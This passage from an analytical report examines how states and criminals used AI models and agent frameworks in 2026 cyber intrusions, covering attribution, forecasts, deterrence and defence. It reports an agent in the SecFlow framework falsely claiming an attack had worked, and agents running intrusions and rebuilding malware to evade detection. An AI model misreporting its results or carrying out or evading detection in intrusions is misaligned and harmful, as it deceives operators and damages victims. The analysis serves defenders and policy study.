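An odd mistake can therefore be much stronger evidence of a model's involvement than neat formatting. The criminal zero-day exploit of May 2026 contained an invented severity score, which helps to justify Google's high confidence that a model was involved. The instruction in KONNI's code is similar evidence, though a person writing a tool for colleagues might also leave such an instruction.

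Even then, the code can indicate that a model probably wrote the exploit, but not whether a model found the flaw. The Google Threat Intelligence Group believes that a model also helped to find the zero-day. Its analysts point out that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which models are good at spotting and older scanning programs usually miss. That is reasonable, but a skilled person could have found the flaw and used a model only to write the exploit.

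Code can contain much stronger evidence that a model wrote it than its general style. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, describes malware by Earth Naga, a China-aligned group. The group had left a model's replies to its requests in the code, and its server held several successive versions, which together showed how the operators had developed the program with AI. Google found similar evidence in CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Its code included comments explaining that certain sections did nothing, which suggests that the attackers had asked a model for harmless-looking filler.

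Investigators will miss anyone who deletes such comments, so the known cases come disproportionately from careless groups. A lack of such traces in other malware is therefore poor evidence that people wrote it.

### Servers that attackers left open

In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' infrastructure, found a server whose files anyone could read. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), published in July, describes 2,431 files in 80 folders, including stolen source code, attack scripts, imitation login pages and hundreds of outputs from AI tools, with notes in simplified Chinese.

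The files show that operators in an actual campaign used Claude Code to run commands, divide up tasks and keep sessions going, and DeepSeek V4-Pro to supply the reasoning, write scripts and revise failed exploits. The recovered AI sessions date from 8 to 12 June. During the wider campaign, the operators scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries.

Hunt.io found convincing evidence of several break-ins:

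- From a Thai government system, the operators took employees' names, positions and national identity numbers.
- They broke into an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints, which could tell an intelligence service about emerging unrest.
- In Taiwan, they compromised a chemical company and a maker of telecommunications equipment, and examined eight other organisations without breaking in. These included drone makers and shipping companies.
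- They extracted details of four administrators from a payment company's website.

Some of the headline claims go beyond the evidence. The summary mentions attacks on Taiwanese government systems, but the detailed account names only companies as victims in Taiwan. The "four countries" in the full title include the United States, where Hunt.io found reconnaissance and unfinished phishing pages but no confirmed intrusion.

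The presence of Claude Code also does not prove that the Claude model helped. Claude Code is a harness that people can run with another company's model. According to Hunt.io, the operators sent the offensive reasoning to DeepSeek. Anthropic may therefore have had little or no record of that work, even though the attackers used its software.

Hunt.io considers the campaign consistent with attackers based in China but does not name a group. The language, the servers in Hong Kong and a link to malware that another company suspected was Chinese all support a base in China. The evidence of a link to the state is weaker. Intelligence officers would value Afghan complaints and information on Taiwanese drone makers, but the operators also attacked financial companies in several regions. A contractor like i-Soon might pursue both kinds of target, as might criminals who sell whatever they find.

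A second discovery by the company shows why Chinese-language notes are not enough to identify a state operation. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a separate campaign that used SecFlow, a framework that divided the work among AI agents and could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. The targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party, which would fit a Chinese espionage campaign. But the most extensive break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, where the operator took 822 account records, along with administrative and health documents.

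A Chinese intelligence service would not normally need to steal a Beijing district's files, so the operator may have been a criminal or a contractor with more than one kind of customer. This mix of foreign and domestic targets is not unique, since GTG-10007's operators also worked against Chinese victims.

The SecFlow files also show a failure that the victim could not have seen. One agent claimed without good evidence that an attack had worked. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the framework kept assigning tasks as if the claim were true. Yu and colleagues saw research agents make the same kind of false claim, and sharing records among agents can apparently spread the mistake. Much of what made the successful attacks work still came from people or from conventional tools that people had written. SecFlow organised the campaign, but it relied on published exploits, leaked passwords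 and ordinary attack scripts.

In another case, an agent running on DeepSeek accidentally made its own files public, and Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered the attacker's session logs. The logs showed the agent looking for weaknesses, downloading published exploits and trying them on targets. Such logs are stronger evidence of what a model did than recovered malware, because investigators can follow the sequence of actions. However, they may cover only one server or a few days of a much longer operation.

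TrendAI found another agent in use in Thailand, where an attacker used Claude Code to scan an organisation's internal network, collect passwords and try to move laterally to other machines. The company thinks the attacker might have been Earth Lamia, a Chinese group, but lists the actor as unknown, so the case is weak evidence about which state, if any, was behind the attack.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea compared

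The table lists cases that investigators attribute to a state or strongly suspect of having a state link. It leaves out the criminal cases and the exposed servers, whose operators may have been private actors.

| Country | Documented uses | Phase of intrusion | Degree of autonomy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Researching people and flaws; improving exploits; writing malware; running penetration-testing agents | Every phase, with most examples in reconnaissance and preparing tools | From advice to agents that worked for hours between approvals | Strong for advice and coding; moderate for agents, because several attributions are only suspicions |
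| Russia | Malware that queries a model; filler code; agents in the espionage operation that Anthropic reported | Initial access, lateral movement, exfiltration and keeping access | Fixed requests in LameHug; agents under human direction in Anthropic's case | Strong for LameHug's use of a model; mostly one company's records for the agents |
| Iran | Phishing, translation and target research; developing malware; an attempted tool for searching personal data | Reconnaissance, initial access, preparing tools and handling data | Low, with people asking for help step by step | Strong that groups used Gemini; weak on how much they gained |
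| North Korea | Posing as recruiters; planning cryptocurrency theft; checking exploits; probably writing KONNI's backdoor | Reconnaissance, initial access and preparing tools | Mostly advice, with automated requests by APT45 | Strong for use of Gemini; moderate for KONNI |

China has the most reported cases and the most evidence of using AI agents. Russia has fewer cases, but they include some of the most serious. Public evidence for Iran and North Korea mostly concerns AI helping with work that people still direct. North Korea also uses AI outside hacking. TrendAI reports that North Koreans seeking remote jobs under false identities use ChatGPT to improve their applications and answer interview questions, and use face-swapping software in interviews. These jobs can give them access to a company without a break-in.

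The table shows the uses that investigators have documented, and they do not watch every country equally well. Suppose two countries each carry out 100 operations with AI. One uses a closely monitored American service in 60 of them, and the other does so in only 10. If the companies catch half of these, they will report 30 operations by the first country and five by the second, even though both use AI equally often.

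Reports on Russian groups illustrate how much the evidence of AI use depends on what a company can observe. TrendAI's report on the first half of 2026 says in its summary that Russian groups used commercial AI, but its chapter on Russia describes no intrusion in which they did. Anthropic, whose cases cover much of the same period, documented a Russian group using agents throughout an espionage operation. A security company can examine malware and stolen credentials on a victim's computers for months without learning that an agent put them there.

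### AI use that leaves no record with a provider

Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on someone else's, and either way its developer has no record of their use to study.

Google suspects that a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, ran such a model inside cloud systems it had already breached. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that this used the victims' computing power and gave commercial AI providers less opportunity to monitor the activity. Detection depended more on victims noticing unexplained computing work, which could be difficult at a university where researchers run large models every day. UNC6508 had previously stayed inside some research networks for more than a year. The published accounts do not explain what the group used the model for, so the case provides little evidence of how capable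 its AI was.

Other states have reasons to use foreign models in this way. According to TrendAI, sanctions have left North Korea short of advanced chips, and its power grid might not support large AI systems. North Korea rents hundreds of servers around the world and uses some to experiment with AI. Russia also struggles to buy enough chips. Both countries can still use models that others have trained, through commercial services or by downloading them.

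Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Private models make it harder to discover that an attacker used AI, and they remove the account records that companies such as Anthropic and Google use for attribution. But an agent on a private server still has to log in to the victim's machines, move between them and copy files, and a security team can notice any of these actions.

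Attribution may also become harder because different attackers increasingly share tools. TrendAI found that the Iranian group MuddyWater had rented a backdoor from a Russian-speaking criminal service. Investigators who found only the backdoor might have blamed the wrong country. If many groups used the same open-weight model and public harness, their attacks could also look similar.

Suppose the intelligence service asks Gemini for a list of pump suppliers, breaks into Harbeck with an agent running on DeepSeek, and sorts the stolen designs with a model on its own computers. Google might see ordinary questions about an industry. Harbeck's staff might find malware and a stolen password, but no sign of which model, if any, had helped. Unless the service left a server open, the theft could be publicly reported as an ordinary intrusion.

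## Government assessments and the argument over who gains

Governments can add secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages or reports from a source inside a hacking group, to what companies report. Outsiders cannot verify that intelligence, but they can compare governments' earlier forecasts with what happened.

### British forecasts and their record

Forecasts from Britain's NCSC are easier to interpret than those of most agencies because it uses probability terms with fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent, and "almost certain" 95 per cent or more. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered the two years from January 2024, and its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. In November 2026 the agency looked ahead to 2028 in a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*,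 and in its annual review. The table below includes the review's forecasts as reported by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*.

| Published | Forecast | NCSC's term | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Only well-resourced actors will make sophisticated use of AI in the next two years | Highly likely | Broadly right; GTG-1002, the Claude espionage case of 2025, was a state operation |
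| May 2025 | AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods | Highly likely | Agrees with what several governments reported in late 2026 |
| May 2025 | Attackers will exploit newly published flaws even sooner | Almost certain | Google has described a system that did this automatically, but one case is not a trend |
| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will use AI automation for evasion and scale by 2027 | Highly likely | Right |
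| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 | Unlikely | Disputable |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Close to true already |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Too early to check |

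The forecast about full automation has held up worst. In November 2026, Google reported an attack with no person involved. The NCSC could reply that it had meant "advanced" attacks, whereas the one Google reported relied on flaws that vendors had already fixed. A July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government came closer to being advanced. According to Lee, up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. But Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, called it only "near-autonomous".

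Even a clear miss would be weak evidence against the NCSC's judgement, because events it calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten. The 2025 assessment also stated, without any probability term, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". That now looks wrong for simpler attacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range suggest that it will soon be wrong for harder ones too.

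In 2025, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term, because they had the money, training data and expertise. It also thought it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and private groups the means to break into networks.

### Warnings from the United States and Europe

The American intelligence agencies have published fewer predictions that can be checked. They released their joint Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026), and the Director of National Intelligence presented it to senators the same day (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies regard China and Russia as the most persistent adversaries in cyberspace and expect advances in AI to speed up operations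 further. They give no date or amount for this increase, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The National Interest (2026) gave the analysis of cyber threats a strong grade but complained that the agencies had hedged on specific operations already under way.

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a more urgent warning that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", the alliance wrote (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Martin also reports that by early November experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation.

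Within a month, several governments had confirmed attacks by AI agents. America's CISA published guidance with its Canadian counterpart on 1 December. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. CISA found that the frameworks changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the attackers' techniques or the flaws they look for. The week before the guidance came out, Switzerland had confirmed its first intrusions aided by an AI agent. Italy's agency described a system of six agents, one coordinating the other five, that compromised large numbers of machines within hours.

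These statements establish that attackers are using agents against real organisations, but they are weaker evidence of who the attackers are. Otto mentions breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board (an education non-profit), all linked to such frameworks, but names no culprit. Anyone can download the frameworks for free, so even the CIA breach, which sounds like espionage, may not have been the work of a state.

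Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information security agency, told organisations to prepare for a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous ones become cheap. The NCSC seems to have moved in the same direction. In November, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it described AI as only "beginning to reshape" the threat, but in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

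### The case that AI narrows the gap

Anthropic made the strongest version of this argument in September 2026. Its investigators wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. Otto reports that they cited campaigns by a state espionage operator, scattered criminals and a lone hacktivist using stolen access keys, each of which would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 cloud access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Google's view at the time partly fits this, since Hultquist was telling defenders to assume every attacker used AI.

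The Italian agency reached a similar conclusion from the victims' side, finding that the frameworks gave less experienced attackers a power and reach they had rarely achieved with traditional hacking. The way most intrusions begin also supports the argument. According to Constantin, 88 per cent of the incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026 started with one of four familiar methods, such as phishing or exploiting an internet-facing program. Martin adds that state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix. A small group with a capable agent can try all of these methods too, so a state's stock of zero-days may give it less of an advantage than it seems to against an ordinary target such as Harbeck Pumps.

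However, Anthropic's cases were unusual, and the students in GTG-10007 already had technical training. Running a framework also still takes knowledge. Ian Gray of the intelligence firm Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray is watching for services that would run the tools for paying customers, which would remove much of this difficulty. In 2025, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to work towards offering such services.

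Part of the disagreement depends on how one measures the gap between small groups and states. Suppose AI raises a small group's chance of breaking into Harbeck from 1 to 10 per cent, and a state's from 60 to 90 per cent. The gap narrows as a ratio, because the state goes from being 60 times as likely to succeed to nine times as likely, but it widens as a difference, from 59 to 80 percentage points. Harbeck's owners would care about the difference if a state wanted their designs. If only criminals were interested in the firm, the owners would notice only that the risk had risen tenfold.

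### The case that states gain most

A model can help someone break in, but it supplies few of the other things that make an intrusion useful. States already have intelligence about which company is worth attacking, access they gained years ago, and enough money to wait. QTFY, a Chinese contractor group described by Lee, operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and few criminal groups could keep one effort going that long. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate, and its company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the army.

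States with existing capacity can also do more with the same model. Lee cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which observed Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, singled out China as "best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In June he had said that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75 per cent probably had links to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). The figure shows that states dominate this kind of attack, but not that AI helped them more than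 other attackers, because it covers attacks with and without AI and comes without an earlier share for comparison. One would also expect states, rather than ordinary thieves, to attack infrastructure.

The claim that states benefit from their own models has the least public support. The NCSC said in 2025 that skilled attackers might build "sovereign" AI systems to find and exploit flaws. But in the documented cases, state groups used publicly available models such as Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. For now, this advantage is a reasonable guess, since secret models may exist and investigators would probably be slow to find them.

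Governments with no cyber force of their own may gain more than either China or criminal gangs, because they have intelligence priorities and money but few skilled hackers. The NCSC thought it almost certain that companies selling hacking tools and services would add AI to their products, and these governments could then buy much of what they need. Most versions of the argument compare a great power with a small gang and leave out everyone in between.

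### Speed against stealth

In February 2026, Hultquist said in CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* that espionage groups may have little use for the speed and scale of AI agents if their operations become easier to detect. On average, he expected AI to help smaller criminal groups more than state-backed hackers.

Speed does not always cost secrecy, though. Take the earlier example in which a person spends 40 hours inside Harbeck, with a 2 per cent risk of discovery each hour, and stays unnoticed about 45 per cent of the time. An agent that finished in two hours would do just as well with a risk of 33 per cent an hour:

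(1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.45, or about 45 per cent.

It could therefore be about 16 times as noticeable in any given hour without adding to the overall risk. This works only if the service wants to take something and leave, because reading Harbeck's mail for a year requires avoiding notice throughout. Even after a two-hour raid, staff who find traces of it will close the way in.

Scale is harder to reconcile with secrecy. If an agent attacks 200 organisations and each has only a 1 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is

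1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87 per cent.

One discovery can expose the whole campaign, because victims and security firms share what they find.

Some groups with links to China have since accepted this risk. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm CrowdStrike attributes to a group it calls Vapor Panda. In October 2026 the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a commercial model to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included government agencies and telecommunications providers, both typical espionage targets. The article also cites Google's finding that another group with links to China gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-November Google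 described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

These cases are evidence against the expectation that spies would hold back, at least for China, but they are weaker evidence against Hultquist's reasoning. CrowdStrike exposed the Vapor Panda campaign within weeks, as one would expect if fast automation is easy to detect, and Sabin does not report how many of the 200 organisations the group entered. A quiet operation that used AI sparingly would not appear in such a count. Hultquist's later advice to assume that all attackers use AI is compatible with his earlier view, since a spy can use a model to translate stolen documents without creating detectable activity on the victim's network.

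A large intelligence service could use both approaches. It could send fast AI agents against hundreds of minor targets, where getting caught would do it little harm, and have people work slowly on the few important ones. The two campaigns would need separate tools and servers, or discovery of the first could expose the second.

The evidence points in different directions for each of the four advantages, as the table shows.

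| | Who seems to gain more | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Small groups, slightly | Criminals lose less when a fast attack sets off alarms | Some Chinese groups now attack just as fast |
| Scale | Roughly even | Criminals can make money from almost any victim, while states can exploit what they steal from many at once | Reports often count targets, and successful break-ins may be far fewer |
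| Skill | Small groups | They lacked the most, so a model adds more | Running the tools still takes knowledge |
| Stealth | States | They can wait, build their own tools and afford to throw them away | The best examples are probably undiscovered |

Models also seem weakest at stealth, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's evasion tasks. So people who know how to stay hidden are still scarce, and states employ many of them. If models become good at hiding, states' advantage could shrink quickly.

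### What happens to attribution

If skill no longer separates states from other attackers, investigators lose one of their clues. As an invented example, suppose that states used to carry out 100 sophisticated intrusions a year and everyone else ten. An investigator who blamed a state for each would have been right 91 per cent of the time. If AI raises the numbers to 120 and 80, that investigator would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Careful investigators, however, never relied on skill alone. They also compare servers, code, victims and working hours, and an AI agent does not remove those clues.

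Attribution is often difficult even when no AI is involved. In early November 2026, someone tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores in one night and spoiled the food. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that the attacker was probably a state posing as a criminal and that Russia was a reasonable first suspect. Others saw possible ties to Iran. There was no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI.

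Lee expects Chinese models to make this worse, partly because the companies behind them do not report misuse the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. In the attack on Taiwan's government, for example, Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source.

If a group uses DeepSeek's own online service, the Chinese company may well have records, but foreign investigators are unlikely to see them. Only a group that runs the model privately keeps its use hidden from the company and anyone with access to the company's files.

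Several cases suggest that losing the provider's records makes investigators' work harder but usually doesn't prevent them from identifying attackers. CrowdStrike attributed Vapor Panda's campaign even though the group used DeepSeek. TeamT5, whose findings Lee relies on, could tell that the attackers had ties to the Chinese state and were using open models. American investigators identified QTFY's company and its government clients in a case that did not depend on AI records. However, these are only the cases that were solved, and nobody can count the groups that used a private model and left too little evidence to be identified.

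Chinese services may also be less private than their users assume. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. According to Otto, one of those requests came from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army and exposed to Anthropic, an American company, surveillance footage of a person the user was tracking. Investigators cannot rely on such exceptions, and this one would not have happened if the user had run a model on their own computers.

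Identifying the model used in an attack would not identify the attacker, because a Russian criminal or a Vietnamese agency can run DeepSeek as easily as a Chinese contractor can. If governments treated the use of a Chinese model as a sign of Chinese responsibility, they would encourage other attackers to use one to hide their identity.

### What happens to deterrence

Deterrence here means discouraging an intrusion by making the attacker expect to pay for it. The victim has to notice the intrusion and find out who was responsible, and its government has to be willing to respond. If the chance of noticing is 50 per cent, the chance of then naming the attacker 60 per cent, and the chance of then punishing it 20 per cent, an attacker can expect punishment in

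0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 per cent of intrusions.

If private models lower the chance of naming the attacker to 40 per cent, the result falls to 4 per cent. But if the attacker also becomes easier to detect, so that victims notice 75 per cent of intrusions, it rises back to 6 per cent. Lee is therefore most likely to be right about groups that use private models and stay hard to detect. A campaign like Vapor Panda's leaves investigators much more evidence.

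These figures are invented, but they also show how little attackers may have to lose. American prosecutors have charged Chinese contractors, including i-Soon's employees, and in August 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains behind QTFY's scanning and relay platforms after eight years of activity. Lee reports that Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10 per cent. These counts include a lot of trivial scanning, but they give no sign that punishment was discouraging anyone. Lee found that officials and companies in Taiwan treated the number almost as routine.

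Espionage has long been hard to deter, and language models from any country probably change that only a little. The stakes are higher for sabotage, because a government that suffers a blackout will want to respond quickly. If more groups can carry out such an attack, the government may punish the wrong country or hesitate so long that the attacker escapes punishment. Britain and the EU blamed a specific unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid that, according to Constantin, could have cut off 500,000 people. Governments can therefore still attribute serious attacks, at least when several of them share what they know.

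### Offensive use by the United States and its allies

The British and American assessments cover threats to their own countries and don't show what those countries do to others. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, confirmed that Britain conducts offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Newsroom America's *UK General Confirms Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the British government had long left these targets unnamed. The article doesn't connect the operations with AI or give details of what they achieved.

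Allied governments have access to capable models and are interested in what they can do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch on a range that the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had helped to review, and Singapore's defence researchers have AEGIS. Neither is evidence that an allied agency has used an agent against a foreign network.

It would still be surprising if none had. The Five Eyes expect AI to transform attack as well as defence, and the NCSC judged in 2025 that highly capable states were best placed to use it, which describes the United States and Britain at least as well as China. American companies also make the strongest models, and open-weight models trail them by some months. If access to the best model matters most, the United States may gain more than China, provided that the companies agree to supply it.

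The public evidence would look lopsided even if both sides used AI equally. Most of it comes from American companies that look for people misusing their products. An American agency using a model under contract would not count as misuse, and outsiders could no more see an agency running a model on classified computers than they can see the private users who worry Lee. Western security firms also have less reason to expose their own governments than foreign ones. Published cases are therefore useful evidence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but they reveal very little about how those countries compare with the ones the reports come from.

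## Evidence on defence and what defenders can expect

The owners of Harbeck Pumps need to know which of their habits have become more dangerous and which defences still work, but they can decide how to protect their pump designs without knowing which government gains most from AI.

### What attackers now do differently

Intrusions are getting faster, which leaves defenders less time to react. In one criminal case that Anthropic described in September 2026, the intruders went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. In another, the intruders used a single stolen developer token (a code that gives a program access to an account) to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If Harbeck's IT manager checks the alerts at eight each morning, an intruder who gets in at six in the evening and takes three hours will finish 11 hours before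 anyone looks.

Attackers can also replace their tools faster. Many security products recognise malware by its signature, a fingerprint of a file already identified as malicious. GTG-20006, the Russian group that used Claude, had agents that automatically rebuilt its tools after a product detected them. The group also designed some of its malware to stop victims' computers from installing security updates, so that the computers would not receive new signatures. Anthropic concluded that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

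Signatures still stop intruders who reuse old tools. A rebuilt program still has to log in, reach other machines and send data out at Harbeck, as the original did. Security products that look for this behaviour should therefore keep more of their value than those that look for known files.

| What a defender can expect | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to react | Criminals took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Observed |
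| More attempts at once | The Vapor Panda group targeted over 200 organisations in 11 days | Observed |
| Faster use of published flaws | Google described a system that turned new fixes into exploits with no person involved | Observed in one case, likely to spread |
| Less value in fixed signatures | GTG-20006's agents rebuilt detected tools | Observed in one state group, likely to spread |
| Many more successful intrusions | The NCSC warns of a sharp rise, but experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November | Likely |
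| Agents that stay hidden for months without human help | Range tests have not measured this, and GPT-6 Astra did poorly at evasion | Speculative |

The expected rise in intrusions is the hardest of these to judge. Richard Horne of the NCSC based his warning on the number of flaws software makers were finding. According to Martin, Horne said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Each fix protects those who install it, but attackers can study it for clues to attacking those who have not. The lack of a matching rise in attacks could mean that most organisations are installing the fixes in time, that attackers are slow to use them, or that victims have not yet noticed the attacks.

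### Defences that still work

Horne also said that AI had not created new ways to attack, and real incidents mostly support this. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies entered real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Better login controls could have stopped some of these highly capable models.

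The strongest common login control is a passkey, a secret that stays on the user's device and does not work on an imitation website. If Harbeck's purchasing clerk used one, a phishing page would have no password to steal. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, is weaker but makes a stolen password much less useful. Neither is a complete defence. GTG-20006 got into many email accounts by tricking people into approving a genuine login for the attackers' device.

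Separating a network into parts means that someone who takes over the clerk's laptop cannot go straight to the pump designs. Suppose this adds five steps to the route. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes all five with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or about 77 per cent.

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time completes them with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. Barriers therefore stop fewer intruders as agents become more reliable. But each extra step is also a chance to notice the intruder. If every step has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, Harbeck gets a warning with probability

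1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or about 41 per cent.

The chance of detecting an agent falls only if agents get better at hiding, which is still one of their weaker skills. Separation is therefore worth much more to a company that also keeps logs of who logged in and what they did, and has someone who reads them.

There are few figures on how much such measures help. The best known concerns Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for organisations that have basic protections in place. NCSC (2024) reported that certified businesses were 92 per cent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Part of the difference is probably because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. The figure also predates capable AI agents, and it is a poor measure of protection against espionage, since a company that never notices a theft makes no claim.

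### Fourteen days to install a fix

Suppose a vendor publishes a fix for Harbeck's remote-access software, and Harbeck takes 14 days to test and install it. The firm is exposed from the day a working exploit appears until the day it installs the fix:

days exposed = installation day − exploit day.

If attackers need until day 10 to write an exploit, Harbeck is exposed for 14 − 10 = 4 days. If a model helps them write one on day 1, the exposure grows to 14 − 1 = 13 days. To get back to four days, Harbeck has to install the fix by day 5.

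The number of attempts matters as well. Assume that on each exposed day there is a 3 per cent chance that someone breaks in. Over four days the risk is

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.11, or about 11 per cent,

and over 13 days it is 1 − 0.97¹³ ≈ 0.33, or about 33 per cent. Now suppose that agents let attackers try three times as many companies, so the daily chance rises to 9 per cent. Even if Harbeck installs the fix by day 5, its risk is

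1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.31, or about 31 per cent.

So even if Harbeck patches fast enough to offset the earlier exploit, it can still be almost as badly off as if it had kept its old schedule and the number of attempts hadn't changed. To reduce the risk further, Harbeck would have to install the fix within hours or take the software off the open internet.

Nobody can fix every flaw quickly. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that more than 40,000 flaws were added to the public CVE register in 2025. In the same year, CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use gained about 400, roughly one for every 100 new CVE entries. Only around 40 of the 400 were zero-days when attackers first used them. Google's count of zero-days for that year is higher, at about eight a month, but on either count a company that quickly fixed the right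 few hundred flaws would have avoided much of the danger. The share of flaws that attackers use could rise if models make it easy to write exploits for flaws they used to ignore.

A fix also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. If the foreign intelligence service enters Harbeck on day 3 and leaves itself another way in, it can still get in after Harbeck installs the fix on day 5. Someone has to check the logs for those two days.

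### The cost of haste

Software updates can cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

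AI's part in this was indirect. Organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI tools had found, and the Director of National Intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime. The NSA case is the clearest example, but it would be a mistake to explain the other outages the same way.

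Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames outages on decades of underinvestment and technical debt. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) defines technical debt as the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilience. The two accounts are consistent, because an old and badly documented system is likely to have more flaws and to fail more often when someone changes it in a hurry.

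Harbeck can weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a break-in. Suppose a rushed fix has a 2 per cent chance of causing an outage that careful testing would have prevented. With the original 3 per cent daily risk of a break-in, installing the fix on day 5 instead of day 14 lowers the chance of a break-in from 33 to 11 per cent. Rushing is then worthwhile if a break-in would cost more than about a tenth as much as the outage. For a machine that outsiders cannot reach directly, the daily risk might be only 0.03 per cent. Rushing would then lower the chance of a break-in by less than 0.3 percentage points, and would be worthwhile only if a break-in cost more than seven times as much as the outage.

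These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company should rush updates mainly for internet-facing systems, and why being able to undo an update helps, since it makes an outage less damaging. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, similarly warned G20 finance ministers in August that faster patching could itself cause problems if firms cannot adapt their testing and recovery safely.

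### AI in the hands of defenders

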